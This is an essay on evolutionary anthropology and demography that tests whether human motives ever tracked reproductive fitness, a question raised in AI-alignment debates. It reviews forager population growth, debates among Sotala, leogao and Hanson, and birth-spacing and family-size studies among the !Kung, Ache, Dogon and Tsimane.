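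The commenter is right about what selection mostly does. Cannell's standard is also very low, since a species can avoid extinction even if what its members strive for has no connection with how many children they leave. His argument may still matter for whether AI will wipe out humanity, but it doesn't support even the weak reading of the historical claim.

### Why large numbers prove little

Another commenter suggested measuring success by total body mass, in which case only cattle beat humans. But cattle are numerous because farmers breed them for food, so their total mass doesn't show that a cow's desires serve its fitness better than a bison's.

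Population size also depends on much besides motives. A population can grow because people have more children or because fewer of them die. World population has more than tripled since 1950, while the average number of births per woman has fallen by about half. Food and energy matter too. Burger and his co-authors describe research on Europe between 1260 and 1840 in which denser population went with lower real wages. In England this link no longer held once coal became a major part of the economy. Much of the growth that impresses Cannell therefore came after people had found new sources of energy and ways of keeping children alive, so it is weak evidence about whether their motives had changed.

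For most of human history, the population hardly grew, yet recent forager populations often grow fast. Anthropologists call this the forager population paradox. Tallavaara and Jørgensen list annual growth rates of 0.26% for the Dobe !Kung, 1.6% for the Hadza and 2% for the Ache, while radiocarbon dates from prehistoric Wyoming and Colorado suggest a long-run rate of about 0.04%. In UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox*, the anthropologist Michael Gurven points out that recent groups grow even without healthcare or clean water. If they also live on worse land than their predecessors, as some experts believe, the slow growth of the past is even more puzzling.

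Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, looked for conditions that would have kept numbers flat. They studied ten small-scale human populations and five groups of wild chimpanzees, and tried four kinds of change:

- different average birth and death rates
- random variation in those rates
- rates that vary together
- occasional catastrophes

To bring growth to zero in most of the human populations, average fertility or survival alone would have had to change by more than any change on record. Catastrophes could bring growth to zero if average birth and death rates also differed slightly from today's. This explanation is possible but unconfirmed, because there is no list of Pleistocene disasters.

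Tallavaara and Jørgensen put more weight on food. They argue that foragers can multiply quickly for a few decades, but that over the long run their numbers can't exceed what the land supports. Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, who then lived mostly by hunting and gathering, fit this fairly well. Their numbers grew by 1–3% a year between crashes. One crash, between 1577 and 1590, came during a war between Russia and Sweden. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people complained of hunger and a shortage of game. The explanations based on food and on war or disease are compatible, because war or disease can cut a population before it reaches the limit of its food. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* (2022) starts from the same idea, that forager populations grow by default and that something scarce must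 have stopped them.

If a population stays level over many generations, women must have an average of about two children who themselves become parents, whatever anyone wants. Suppose there are two valleys with the same amount of food. People in one care most about leaving descendants, while people in the other want sex, meat and respect, and have children as a result. Both valleys would fill up, and after a few centuries you couldn't tell them apart by population size. The long period of near-zero growth is therefore no evidence that forager motives served fitness badly.

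Population growth in good decades is slightly more informative. It shows that recent foragers had more than enough surviving children to replace themselves, so their motives were at least good enough to rebuild the population after a disaster. It doesn't show whether they could have raised more.

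## The view that children were always one goal among several

Foragers might also have raised fewer children than they could because they wanted other things. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, argues for this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which disputes item 15 of Yudkowsky's list. In Sotala's account, people have always weighed children against other goods and had fewer when children were a burden. He argues that people were already doing this before farming, and that contraception only made it easier.

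### Moths and their breeder

Sotala first objects to the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He thinks selection favours particular traits, and that these change with conditions. Pale peppered moths were once the most common kind in England because birds struggled to see them. When factory soot blackened some cities, dark moths became more common there, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back.

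Sotala illustrates the role of fitness by imagining that he breeds moths. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, which can be light or dark. He starts with 100 moths: 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He likes pale moths, so he breeds all of the 36, three-quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitness is therefore 45 and 32.5. But his goal was pale moths, and the fitness values only measure how strongly he favoured them. If he had favoured dark moths instead, the dark version would have had the higher fitness.

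Leo Gao, an AI researcher who posts as leogao, agreed with most of the biology but not with this comparison. A breeder can pick any colour and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce, but in the wild nobody picks the colour. Dark wings spread in sooty cities because dark moths survived and reproduced better there, and the same is true of pale wings elsewhere. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so Gao thinks it is reasonable to call them what selection optimises.

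This view seems right, but it makes little difference to the history, because researchers can count how many surviving children people had whichever description they prefer.

A more important example from Sotala is the evolution of trees. Some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, and each puts energy into wood that bushes put into fruit, so selection has lowered the average number of offspring. A human taste for prestige could have spread in the same way, if each man gained by outdoing his rivals but the competition left them with fewer children overall. In that case the strong reading of the historical claim would fail even in an environment that never changed.

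### Fewer children when children are a burden

Sotala lists three separate desires that bear on reproduction: to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that births resulted mainly from the desire for sex, and he thinks this can't be the full explanation. A baby needs years of care and will die if its parents neglect it, so people who wanted only sex would have left few descendants, even without contraception. Foragers could also limit their families by infanticide, so Sotala thinks people could already choose whether to raise children before they had contraception.

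People also want to make art, explore, hear stories and win respect, and Sotala thinks they weigh these wants against one another according to their circumstances. His evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey by the anthropologist David Lancy. Lancy writes that adults gain from having many children when relatives take over much of the childcare and the children's work soon makes up for what they consume. Forager children often depend on adults well into their teens, and foragers prefer to have fewer children. Farmers can put children to work early, and the Beng of West Africa may welcome them as "little slaves". A young child can also watch a flock or tend a simple machine, so herders and early factory workers had large families too.

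On this view, modern parents weigh the same wants as their ancestors under new conditions. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of the people polled neither had nor wanted children, leaving 78% who had or wanted them. This shows that the desire for children is still common, but not that it still increases fitness much. The 78% includes couples who badly want one child and have only one, and if every couple did the same, each generation would be half the size of the last.

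In his reply, leogao accepted that people have kept the desires they evolved with, and said he had never heard anyone claim that a new desire, such as a drive to make art, had suddenly appeared. He argued that the same desires now have different results. He was willing to bet that even foragers had enough children to more than replace themselves, and he said that taboos limited infanticide.

The bet is safe for recent foragers, since most of their populations were growing, but it can't hold on average across all of prehistory. Even where it holds, it doesn't show whether foragers could have raised more children.

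Sotala and leogao disagree partly about when the taboos arose. Sotala thinks they developed in farming cultures, and that contraception let people limit births without breaking a taboo, which brought them closer to how foragers had lived. In leogao's view, foragers already had the taboos. Another commenter objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a pregnancy, which is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. Sotala answered that he hadn't meant the two were equivalent. A method so hard on the mother would have given people much less control over family size than the pill does.

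Even if Sotala is right that foragers wanted small families, modern technology may still have broken the link between that desire and reproductive fitness. A forager who has a baby every two years might bear eight children and lose six because she can't carry and feed them all. Her sister, who wants fewer children and waits four years between births, might bear five and lose two, leaving her with three survivors instead of two. If both women had a clinic and a grocery shop, and every child lived, the first would have eight children and the sister five. The sister would weigh her wants exactly as before, but she would end up with three fewer surviving children than the first woman rather than one more.

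Yudkowsky could accept every step of this story, which would be a good example of the break he has in mind. Small forager families count against his account only if people kept them smaller than was good for their fitness. Lancy comes close to saying this about the Ache, who, he writes, put their own welfare ahead of their children's. But even that could serve fitness, because a mother who survives can have another child, while a baby whose mother dies will often die too.

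### Are rich people turning back into foragers?

Sotala gets some of his support from the economist Robin Hanson. *Two Types of People* (Hanson, 2010) compares foragers and farmers. Foragers move often, work fewer hours, talk openly about sex, dislike inequality and have fewer children. Farmers work longer at duller jobs, accept rank, stay faithful to a spouse and believe in powerful gods. The two descriptions also sound like modern liberals and conservatives. Hanson thinks people live like farmers when they are poor and like foragers once they can afford to.

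Hanson gave his reasons in other posts from 2010, which the blogger Arjun Panickssery has collected under the title *Our Past*. He argued that farming required self-control that did not come naturally to foragers. Communities enforced it through fear of angry gods and of being cast out, and these threats frightened people living close to starvation more than they frighten the rich and safe. Hanson predicted that as incomes rose, attitudes would keep moving toward those of foragers, with less war, less cruelty and more casual sex. He made an exception for submission to teachers and bosses, because creating wealth through industry depends on it.

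In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson tried to test the idea by asking three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, then score each change as a move toward forager or farmer ways. Excluding changes that were hard to classify, 89% of those in the last hundred years were toward forager ways. The figures were 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726.

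The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weak because the same models chose the changes and scored them, and they may well have learned what counts as forager-like from Hanson's writing. The test also does little to explain family size. Births in France began their long decline in the late eighteenth century, when by this count the drift toward forager ways had barely started.

Hanson's two types are also very broad. Eric Michael Johnson's review of marriage customs instead started from the details and worked upward, a method the blogger Razib Khan called "thick" in an early response to Hanson, *Farmers, foragers, and us* (2010). Details could be a problem for Hanson's theory. If some past foragers lived in settled societies with inherited rank, as Singh and Glowacki argue, then there was no single set of forager attitudes for rich people to return to.

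Better evidence is conceivable. For the part of the theory that concerns children, it would have to settle several things:

- Did foragers *want* fewer children than farmers did? A low birth rate isn't enough to show this, because hunger and long breastfeeding also reduce births. Interviews with foragers who are taking up farming would help, especially if the number of children they hoped for rose as children became more useful.
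- Does wealth shrink families even where children still earn their keep? Hanson's theory predicts that it does, while Lancy's account suggests that prosperous farmers with work for small hands should go on having many. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm in communal colonies, have large families in rich countries. Hanson could reply that strict religion has kept their farmer attitudes alive, so a secular group would make a better test.
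- Did richer countries go first? England industrialised before France and was richer, but its birth rate began its lasting fall about a century later. This counts against any theory in which wealth alone is responsible.

Birth rates are also a problem for Hanson's suggestion. If about half of forager children die before fifteen, a forager population can grow only if women bear more than four children on average. Women in most rich countries bear fewer than two. If people had simply gone back to wanting as many births as foragers did, they would have much larger families. The suggestion is more plausible if foragers cared about the number of *living* children, since two survivors per couple is close to the long-run average. But famine, disease and war helped determine that average, along with what people wanted.

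### Hanson's own verdict

Sotala writes that if Hanson is right, there has been no break between what evolution "intended" and what people do. Hanson himself concludes the opposite. In *Future Fertility*, he observes that people in rich countries could leave far more descendants than they do, and infers that their instincts mistake modern life for some ancient situation in which having fewer children made sense. *Fertility Fall From Selection Neglect* calls the worldwide decline in fertility "pretty clearly biologically maladaptive".

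Hanson has proposed several explanations of the mistake. In one, some ancestors were rich enough that their children might become kings or queens and have a great many children of their own. It made sense for such parents to have fewer children and spend more on the status of each. Because average wealth rarely changed much, being rich was a reliable sign of high rank, and people may have evolved to respond to wealth itself. Nearly everyone in a modern city is rich by ancient standards, so nearly everyone now behaves as those rich ancestors did.

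Another explanation is that people copy the successful but are misled about what made them successful. Suppose one wealthy couple divide their fortune between two children and another couple divide an equal fortune among eight. The two heirs will be more impressive adults than the eight, and neighbours who ask how they succeeded will learn that their parents had a small family. The neighbours won't notice that the other couple have four times as many children. Hanson adds that people probably copied small families only if they considered themselves rich, which would explain why the habit used to stay within the elite.

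Research on status points in a similar direction. *Status competition, inequality, and fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) uses models of competition for rank to explore why fertility declines. Hooper suspects that the desire for status misfires in huge, anonymous societies with endless goods to show off, so people invest too much in pursuing it. Hanson and the economist Bill Dickens once proposed a version of the idea that holds up less well, in which women who feel rich put more effort into status and less into children. A critic on Econlib replied that men would then want more children than women do, and that the gap would grow with wealth, but men and women around the world largely agree on how many children they want.

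All of these explanations are compatible with people weighing their wants as they always have. In each, the result is now bad for fitness because people are responding to a cue, such as wealth or the example of successful neighbours, that no longer indicates what it once did. Hanson therefore supports both Sotala's claim that human wants have continued and leogao's claim that their results have changed.

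### A wish for grandchildren

A separate argument about the past comes from the comments on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, a post about training AI. One commenter argued that evolution could not have made people want inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept, but could have made them want surviving grandchildren, and to some degree did. Another disagreed, citing his own feelings. He felt better imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but imagining a hundred felt worse, partly because he likes calm. Day to day, the wish to read books motivated him far more than any thought of descendants.

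He then imagined replacing all his motives, including comfort, curiosity, competition and status, with a single wish for as many grandchildren as possible. He claimed that this altered person would have higher fitness than he does, especially today but "probably also in the ancestral environment".

He is almost certainly right about the present. The claim about the past would matter more to the history, because if a forager with this one wish would have left more descendants than other foragers, then ordinary human drives lowered people's fitness from the start. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that an early human who aimed at fitness would have done badly is that calculating inclusive fitness takes modern biology. That reason doesn't apply to the wish for grandchildren, because anyone can count them.

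Counting children is easier than planning for them, though. A forager with no other motive would have to work out that joining in tonight's singing makes friends, that friends share meat when a hunter is ill, and that the meat might save a child three years from now. Someone who likes singing joins in without calculating any of this. Other people may also be wary of a man whose every kindness is a means to grandchildren, and choose companions who enjoy their company. When pleasure and calculation lead to the same act, acting on pleasure is faster and has no drawback. The forager with a single motive does better only when the two differ, such as when he skips a third night of singing to mend a trap. Nobody has measured how often such occasions arose in a camp, and the commenter offers no evidence beyond his own introspection.

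He does suggest why selection might not have produced a better mind, if one was possible. Our ancestors may not have had the time or intelligence for such long plans, and selection can only adapt existing machinery, as Yudkowsky also argues.

Sotala's argument doesn't depend on any of this. He claims that selection gave people several wants and a flexible way of weighing them, which could have been the best design selection could produce. Robson (2001), writing for economists, asks why evolution would give people preferences at all, and whether those preferences are adaptive. One plausible answer is that circumstances change faster than genes do. A drought or a husband's death can make another baby too hard to support within months, and a woman who wants children, food and rest can adapt better than one with a fixed urge to conceive every second year.

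Even the best motives natural selection could produce might not maximize fitness. A forager who put his own comfort ahead of a fourth child would fail the optimum test, because he could have acted otherwise, whatever his genes inclined him to do. But if ordinary drives left foragers with one-tenth fewer grandchildren than they could have had, and leave people today with nine-tenths fewer, then motives were never perfectly matched to fitness, and the match also became much worse later.

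## Whether foragers and farmers had as many surviving children as they could

We need to know how many children foragers could have raised to tell whether their shortfall was anything like one-tenth. Finding that number is the most direct form of the optimum test, which biologists ran on birds before anthropologists tried it on people.

### From birds' nests to human families

In the 1940s the British ornithologist David Lack argued that selection acts on individuals, so birds that raised as many young as they could would soon outbreed any that held back. He therefore rejected naturalists' earlier view that birds in dangerous places laid more eggs because their species needed to replace the dead. In his model, the best clutch is the largest one whose chicks the parents can usually feed.

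The model multiplies the number of eggs by each chick's chance of surviving. Suppose each chick would have a 75% chance in a nest of four, 70% in a nest of five and 50% in a nest of six. The parents can expect 3 survivors from four eggs, 3.5 from five and 3 from six, so they should lay five. A sixth chick would have a 50% chance of surviving, but it would take enough food from the other five to reduce their expected survivors from 3.5 to 2.5. In general, another chick raises the expected number of survivors if its own chance of surviving is greater than the total reduction in its siblings' chances.

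Lack tested this by moving newly hatched chicks from one nest to another. If parents already have the best number, both enlarged and reduced broods should yield fewer survivors than broods left alone. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that in later experiments of this kind, the untouched broods sometimes did best, but in other cases the enlarged or even the reduced ones did. This is partly because birds breed more than once. Kestrels that received extra chicks raised more young that season but were also more likely to die before the next one, so they left fewer young over their lives.

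This complication matters even more for people. A woman usually bears one child at a time over twenty years or more, and she knows how the last child is doing before she conceives the next. Anthropologists have therefore tested Lack's idea on both the interval between births and the total number of births, with different results. Nobody can settle the matter with Lack's experiment, because it would require moving babies between households at random.

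Economists use a version of the quantity–quality trade-off that Gary Becker introduced in 1960 to explain why richer parents often have fewer children. Becker assumed that parents get satisfaction both from the number of their children and from how well each one does, whereas in the biological version a child's health or schooling counts only so far as it leads to more descendants. A couple who are happier with two thriving children than with six hungry ones choose sensibly by Becker's standard, but they make a mistake by Lack's if four of the six would have lived and had families of their own.

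### Birth spacing among the !Kung and the Ache

!Kung women who foraged in the Kalahari usually had babies about four years apart, and they had a saying that a woman who bears one child after another, like an animal, has a permanent backache. Mothers walked long distances for food and carried it home, along with any child too small to walk. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones took the saying seriously, and in 1978 he and the biologist Richard Sibly calculated how much a mother would have to carry at different intervals between births. They found that the load rose steeply once the interval fell much below four years.

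In 1986 Blurton Jones used records of !Kung births and deaths to compare birth spacing with child survival. Children born after short intervals died so much more often that women who waited about four years between births could expect the most surviving children. Most women did wait about that long, which suggests that they had about as many surviving children as they could.

A woman who halves the interval between births has twice as many babies over a given number of years, so she ends up with fewer surviving children only if each baby's chance of living falls by more than half. Crowding that killed one child in five would be terrible for a family, but the shorter interval would still leave more survivors.

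Later studies counted the children women had over their whole lives and found no disadvantage to large families. In 1988 Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending found no relation among the !Kung between how many children a woman bore and how likely those children were to survive. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also describe a 2000 study by Patricia Draper and Raymond Hames, in which !Kung with more brothers and sisters had more children of their own. Draper and Hames attributed this to siblings helping one another with food, childcare, access to places to forage, and quarrels.

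These findings can be reconciled with the 1986 result. A new baby displaces an eighteen-month-old from the breast but not a four-year-old, who may even be useful. So eight births spread over twenty-five years can do less harm than four births in six years. Stronger mothers may also have both more babies and healthier ones, which would hide any harm from additional births. Both kinds of study therefore indicate that births in quick succession are dangerous, but they leave open whether !Kung women would have raised more children by giving birth to more.

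Harpending raised a different doubt about the !Kung, suggesting that sexually transmitted infections, which spread when more herders arrived in the 1950s, had made many women unable to conceive. The !Kung had unusually few births for a people without contraceptives. *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history* (Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell) gives estimates of 4.7 and 5.05 births per !Kung woman, compared with 6.2 for the Hadza and 8.3 for the Ache. If infection accounts for much of this difference, the small average family is weak evidence of what !Kung women wanted or chose. Infection would not by itself overturn the finding about birth intervals, because that finding concerns which babies lived after their mothers had conceived.

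The best test in another group of foragers, the Ache, gave the opposite result. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado interviewed the Ache between 1977 and 1995 and reconstructed births and deaths from the years when the Ache lived entirely in the forest. They controlled for the mother's age and weight, and for whether the previous baby had died, because a mother who loses a baby stops nursing and tends to conceive again sooner. Shorter intervals between births were still associated with more child deaths, as among the !Kung. But Blurton Jones and his co-authors report that the effect was "much too weak" to make the observed intervals the best ones. On these figures, Ache women would have had more surviving children if they had spaced births much more closely, even though they already had more than eight babies each.

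The weak effect of birth spacing on child deaths may partly reflect the mothers' good judgement. Ache women warned one another not to have the next baby too soon, because there would not be enough milk for the older child. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, writes that they managed to follow this advice by one means or another. He reports no significant effect of the interval *after* a child's birth on whether that child died, and only a small effect of the interval before it. If women avoided having another baby when it would have endangered the previous child, then the short intervals on record come mostly from mothers who could cope with them, and are a poor guide to how many children would have died if other mothers had spaced births as closely.

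Hill and Hurtado suggested that help from relatives also hides the harm of having babies close together. Suppose a grandmother has two grown daughters. One has three small children close in age and can't feed them all, and the other has one child. The grandmother moves in with the first daughter because she can save more grandchildren there, and all three children live. An anthropologist would then record a mother who had babies in quick succession and lost none. However, the second daughter now has no help and may wait longer before having another baby. A count of the first daughter's own children leaves out this effect on her sister, but her inclusive fitness includes it.

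There is some evidence that this kind of help matters. When a Hadza mother was nursing a baby, her older children's growth correlated with how many hours their grandmother worked, but not with how many hours their mother worked. Hill and Hurtado offered another possible explanation, that the Ache were living in a time of plenty. If forager populations grew fast and then crashed, as the population growth figures suggest, a harm that didn't appear in good decades could have been severe in bad ones.

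The Ache were close to an optimum in one respect, the age at which women first gave birth. A girl who grows for longer becomes a heavier woman, and heavier Ache women had shorter intervals between births. But if she waits too long, she loses years in which she could have had children, and she may die before she has any. Hill and Hurtado modeled this trade-off with real figures for growth and mortality. The best age they calculated for a first birth was close to the actual Ache age of 17.5 years. With !Kung weights and death rates, the model gave a slightly higher age, and !Kung women did start later, at about 19. However, the model also predicted that Ache women would be heavier than they were. The test mainly concerns the timing of growth and puberty, which girls don't choose, and selection can adapt that timing closely to local conditions without giving them any corresponding motive.

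### Farmers and the African surveys

The surprising results from foragers led researchers to look at small-scale farmers and at European parish records, where samples are larger. The studies, reviewed by Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, generally found that when women bore more children, a smaller share of them survived, a pattern Pennington and Harpending had looked for but not found. But in all except one study, the women with the most births still had the most surviving children.

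The exception is a 2002 study of the Dogon, who farm in Mali. Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie reported that the number of surviving children fell at the highest levels of fertility, and that 83% of Dogon women had the number of births that maximised how many children reached the age of ten. Taken alone, this result clearly passes the optimum test. The sample was fairly small, but Strassmann and Gillespie followed families over time instead of relying on mothers' memories, and they accounted for more differences between families than most researchers do. The Dogon may be unusual, or other studies may have been too crude to detect the same pattern elsewhere.

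An area of northern Ghana with similarly harsh conditions gave a different result. *Quality-quantity tradeoff of human offspring in adverse environment*, a study of 2,461 groups of siblings, estimated the harm from each additional child at 2.3%. If this means that every child's chance of surviving fell by 2.3 percentage points, an eighth child would reduce the expected number of survivors among the other seven by about 0.16, which is far less than the eighth child's own chance of growing up.

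In the largest study, *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (2012), Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson combined national health surveys from 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. Among children born between five and ten years before each survey, they examined how survival to age five varied with the number of births the mother had had by the time of the survey. They adjusted for her age, height, education, wealth, marital status and whether she lived in a town.

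Each additional birth went with a 14% fall in the odds of survival for each of the mother's children, where the odds are the number of children who lived for every one that died. In the sample as a whole the odds were 5.9, a survival rate of about 86%. A 14% cut takes the odds to 5.1 and the survival rate to about 84%, which is about two more deaths per hundred children.

To illustrate what this implies for family size, we can assume that a child's odds of survival are 5.9 if its mother has five births, and that each further birth multiplies those odds by 0.86. The expected number of survivors is the number of births multiplied by each child's probability of survival.

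| Births | Odds of survival | Chance of survival for each child | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 81% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 74% | 7.4 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 57% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 38% | 7.6 |

The number of surviving children peaks at fifteen births. A sixteenth baby would have a 53% chance of surviving, but it would lower the chances of each of the other fifteen by almost four percentage points, so the expected number of survivors would fall slightly.

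Lawson and his co-authors made the same kind of calculation with their full model. In Mali, where almost one child in four died before the age of five, tall, educated and wealthy women in towns would have had the most surviving children with around 14 births. For short, poor and uneducated women in the countryside, the best number was around 19. In all 27 countries, women had far fewer births than the model's optimum, with averages ranging from 3.3 in Namibia and Zimbabwe to 7.3 in Niger.

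The exact optima are unreliable. Fewer than 5% of the mothers had more than ten births, so the model's curve beyond that point assumes that the same pattern continues. Lawson and colleagues think the number of survivors would probably level off instead of falling, because most deaths come in the first few years, and the eldest children are past the worst danger before the last ones are born. But the shortfall doesn't depend on that part of the curve. In the worked example, a woman with seven births would have gained 0.6 of a surviving child from an eighth, and women with eight births are common in the data.

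The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a baby's death can lead to another birth as well as the reverse. Parents may have another child to replace one who died, or extra children because they expect to lose some. Lawson and his co-authors tried to rule this out by separating the effect of younger siblings, whose births might have followed a death. Each additional birth still lowered a child's odds of survival by 10%. If part of this remaining association also comes from deaths leading to births, then large families reduce child survival even less than they estimated, and the shortfall in surviving children is larger.

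These women were not foragers. The surveys date from 2003 to 2008, when most of the countries had some vaccination and clinics, and 18% of married women in the region used modern contraceptives. Some of the women with small families had therefore chosen to have few children, using methods no Stone Age couple had. Child mortality was also higher among foragers than even in Mali.

Lawson and his co-authors found that having fewer children generally did less to improve each child's chance of survival in places where more children died. Each additional birth cut the odds of survival by 11% in Chad but by 19% in Lesotho, where fewer children died. They attribute this to infections such as malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea, which cause two-thirds of child deaths in poor countries. A mother without clean water or medicine can't do much to prevent these, however few children she has. Once she has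 given the basic care that most mothers manage, avoiding another birth does little to protect the children she has. If most child deaths in the past were also hard to prevent, foragers and early farmers had even less to gain from small families.

The surveys also support Blurton Jones on spacing, since bearing seven children endangered them mainly when the births were close together. Each additional birth cut a child's odds of survival by 28% if the mother was under 25, and so had fitted her births into a few years, but by only 10% if she was 40 or over.

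The weak reading of the historical claim fits this evidence. In nearly every population studied before the spread of contraceptives, women with more births had more surviving children, so any desire that led to more births would have raised fitness. But the evidence counts against the strong reading unless someone can explain why women stopped so far below the number of births that appears to yield the most surviving children.

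### Why women had fewer than the best number

Having babies may harm mothers and their families more than these studies show. A woman who dies giving birth to her eighth child can't have a ninth, and her younger children may die without her. Surveys that interview living women miss such families. But the risk of death would have to be very high to explain the gap. Suppose a mother's death in childbirth means three fewer surviving children, counting both the small children who die after her and the babies she would have had later. About one birth in five would have to kill the mother to cancel the 0.6 of a surviving child she gains from an eighth birth. Even before modern medicine, the risk was usually nearer one in a hundred. Slower damage to her health could also reduce the gain, but nobody has measured that well.

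Other disadvantages of having many children may appear only when the children grow up. In two groups of East African herders, men with more brothers had fewer children, because brothers had to share the livestock they needed in order to marry. Sisters had no such effect on one another. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where land was inherited, but brothers made little difference where the government had redistributed land.

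For a family with land or cattle, a fourth surviving son might add few grandchildren. Mathematical models show that this could in principle make a smaller family better for fitness. But farmers and herders mostly had many children and favoured some of them, for example by leaving the whole farm to one son. This is understandable, since they could not know which sons would live. Inheritance also cannot explain small families among foragers, who have little to leave.

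Differences between mothers may hide how much an extra birth lowers the survival of a woman's children. A strong, well-fed woman may have more babies than a weak one and lose fewer of them, so having many babies looks harmless. If the weak woman tried to have as many, she might lose most of them. Each woman could then be having the number of babies that leaves her with the most surviving children, even though the combined figures make it look as if every woman would raise more children by having more babies.

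This is the most serious objection to the studies of lifetime fertility, and biologists distrust non-experimental work on animals for the same reason. Lawson and his co-authors looked for signs of the problem and found few. Tall and wealthy mothers didn't have more births than others, and adjusting for the differences between mothers slightly reduced the estimated loss, from 16% to 14%, instead of increasing it. Still, height and household goods are rough measures that don't capture how much help a woman has from her mother, or how she feels when food is short.

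Perhaps most women couldn't have had many more children than they did. A woman who has a baby every two years from the age of 18 until she is 42 will have thirteen, one fewer than the lower of the two optima for Mali. Pregnancy lasts nine months, twins are rare, and frequent nursing delays ovulation. A woman who is underfed, overworked or ill is also less likely to conceive and more likely to miscarry. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think that these responses, which protect the mother's survival, explain more of the variation in family size before the demographic transition than any weighing of the number of children against their quality. Their view fits well with the evidence that the Ethiopian women had more babies once taps spared them from carrying water.

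A woman doesn't fail the optimum test by missing options her body ruled out, so fourteen or nineteen births is the wrong standard for most women. Ten would be fairer, since some women in every large sample reach it. In the worked example, a woman with seven births has about 23% fewer surviving children than a woman with ten. Hunger and illness must account for part of that difference, so 23% is a rough upper limit on how much a woman's wants could have reduced her number of surviving children in those conditions.

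Finally, people may have had fewer children because they wanted other things. They could put off marriage to find a better partner, leave a husband and take years to find another, or avoid sex after a birth. Some of these choices could still serve fitness. For example, a woman who waits two years for a husband who hunts well may have one fewer birth but prevent two child deaths. Other choices may have been only a matter of comfort or affection.

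One pattern suggests that women's wishes had some effect on how many children they had. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that women tend to have more babies if they live with their husband's parents and fewer if they live with their own. Women also come closer to the family size they prefer when their mother lives nearby. Extra food and childcare from either set of grandparents should raise the number of births. A likely reason women have fewer when they live with their own parents is that their parents help them resist pressure to have another baby. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder warn that the evidence on how couples and their relatives influence births is still mostly anecdotal.

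Researchers who find fewer births than would produce the most surviving children rarely conclude that people's motives failed to serve reproductive fitness. Hill and Hurtado inferred that spacing births closely must have drawbacks they hadn't measured, and Lawson and his co-authors concluded much the same about large families in Africa. This is a reasonable way to look for new drawbacks, but it is circular as evidence for the strong reading, because it assumes that selection brought births close to the best number and then treats every gap as a sign that something is missing from the calculation. Hill's work on food had the same problem. So far the Dogon are the only clear case in which women had about as many surviving children as they could. The !Kung are a disputed second case, and nobody has fully explained why most other groups differ from the predicted best number.

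### How many children people wanted

In the worked example, a mother who gives birth seven times can expect to bury one child, or at most two, while fifteen births would leave her with the most surviving children but six or seven to bury. According to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, evolutionary theory implies that parents should readily sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, if another birth would leave more descendants. Someone who wanted descendants above all else would accept the extra deaths. The aim test is meant to check whether real people would, and one way to start is to ask them how many children they want.

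The best evidence comes from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, who grow plantains, rice and manioc and also hunt, fish and gather. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017) reports a population of about 16,000 in more than 90 villages, growing by over 3.5% a year. McAllister, Gurven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Women Have More Children Than They Want?*, collected the birth histories of 305 Tsimane women and found that they tended to have more children than the number they called ideal. Estrada, on the University of California, Santa Barbara's news site, put the average at nine births. Both men and women told the researchers that they wanted fewer.

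By ordinary standards, the Tsimane left a very large number of descendants, but not because they wanted so many. If anything, this result understates the gap between how many children they wanted and how many they had. Few parents like to say they would rather not have had their youngest child, so people with large families tend to raise their stated ideal to match.

The wording of the question, however, favors a lower number, because the interviewers asked each woman for the best number of children to have "so that you can live well". A woman might think that five children would give her the easiest life and still be glad to have nine. To find out whether she values descendants above comfort, one would have to ask what she would give up for a sixth child, or watch what she does when the two conflict. Her answer does show that the number she considers comfortable is lower than the number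 she had.

McAllister and her co-authors considered three reasons why women might have more children than they considered ideal. Husbands might have the final say, women might have become healthier and more fertile, or parents might see little benefit in having fewer children and spending more on each. The evidence that husbands decide is weak. *Fertility intentions and outcomes in Indonesia*, which reviews earlier work on disagreements between spouses, notes that Tsimane couples in which only the husband wanted another child were no more likely to have one than couples who agreed. Among the Mpimbwe, who farm in western Tanzania, men also wanted more children than women did, but women who stayed with one husband did not have more.

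The other two reasons fit better. Women who lived closer to town exceeded their ideal number of children by more, and they were also in better physical condition. Even there, McAllister and colleagues found, 64% valued traditional skills more than schooling, and 88% thought that living in town was not feasible for them. A mother who doesn't expect school to lead to a job gains little by having only three children so that she can educate them. The correlation with distance from town was weak (r = −0.189), so most of the variation between women had other causes.

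Tsimane women seem to weigh children against other goods, as Sotala would expect, but their wishes didn't determine how many children they had. In that respect they are closer to Yudkowsky's picture, in which births followed from sex and good health whether or not anyone was trying for more descendants. The Tsimane are a less certain guide to the past, however, because in remote villages, where women live more as their grandmothers did, the number of births was closer to the number women wanted. Leaner women conceive less easily, so foragers who were hungrier than these women may have seldom had more children than they wanted.

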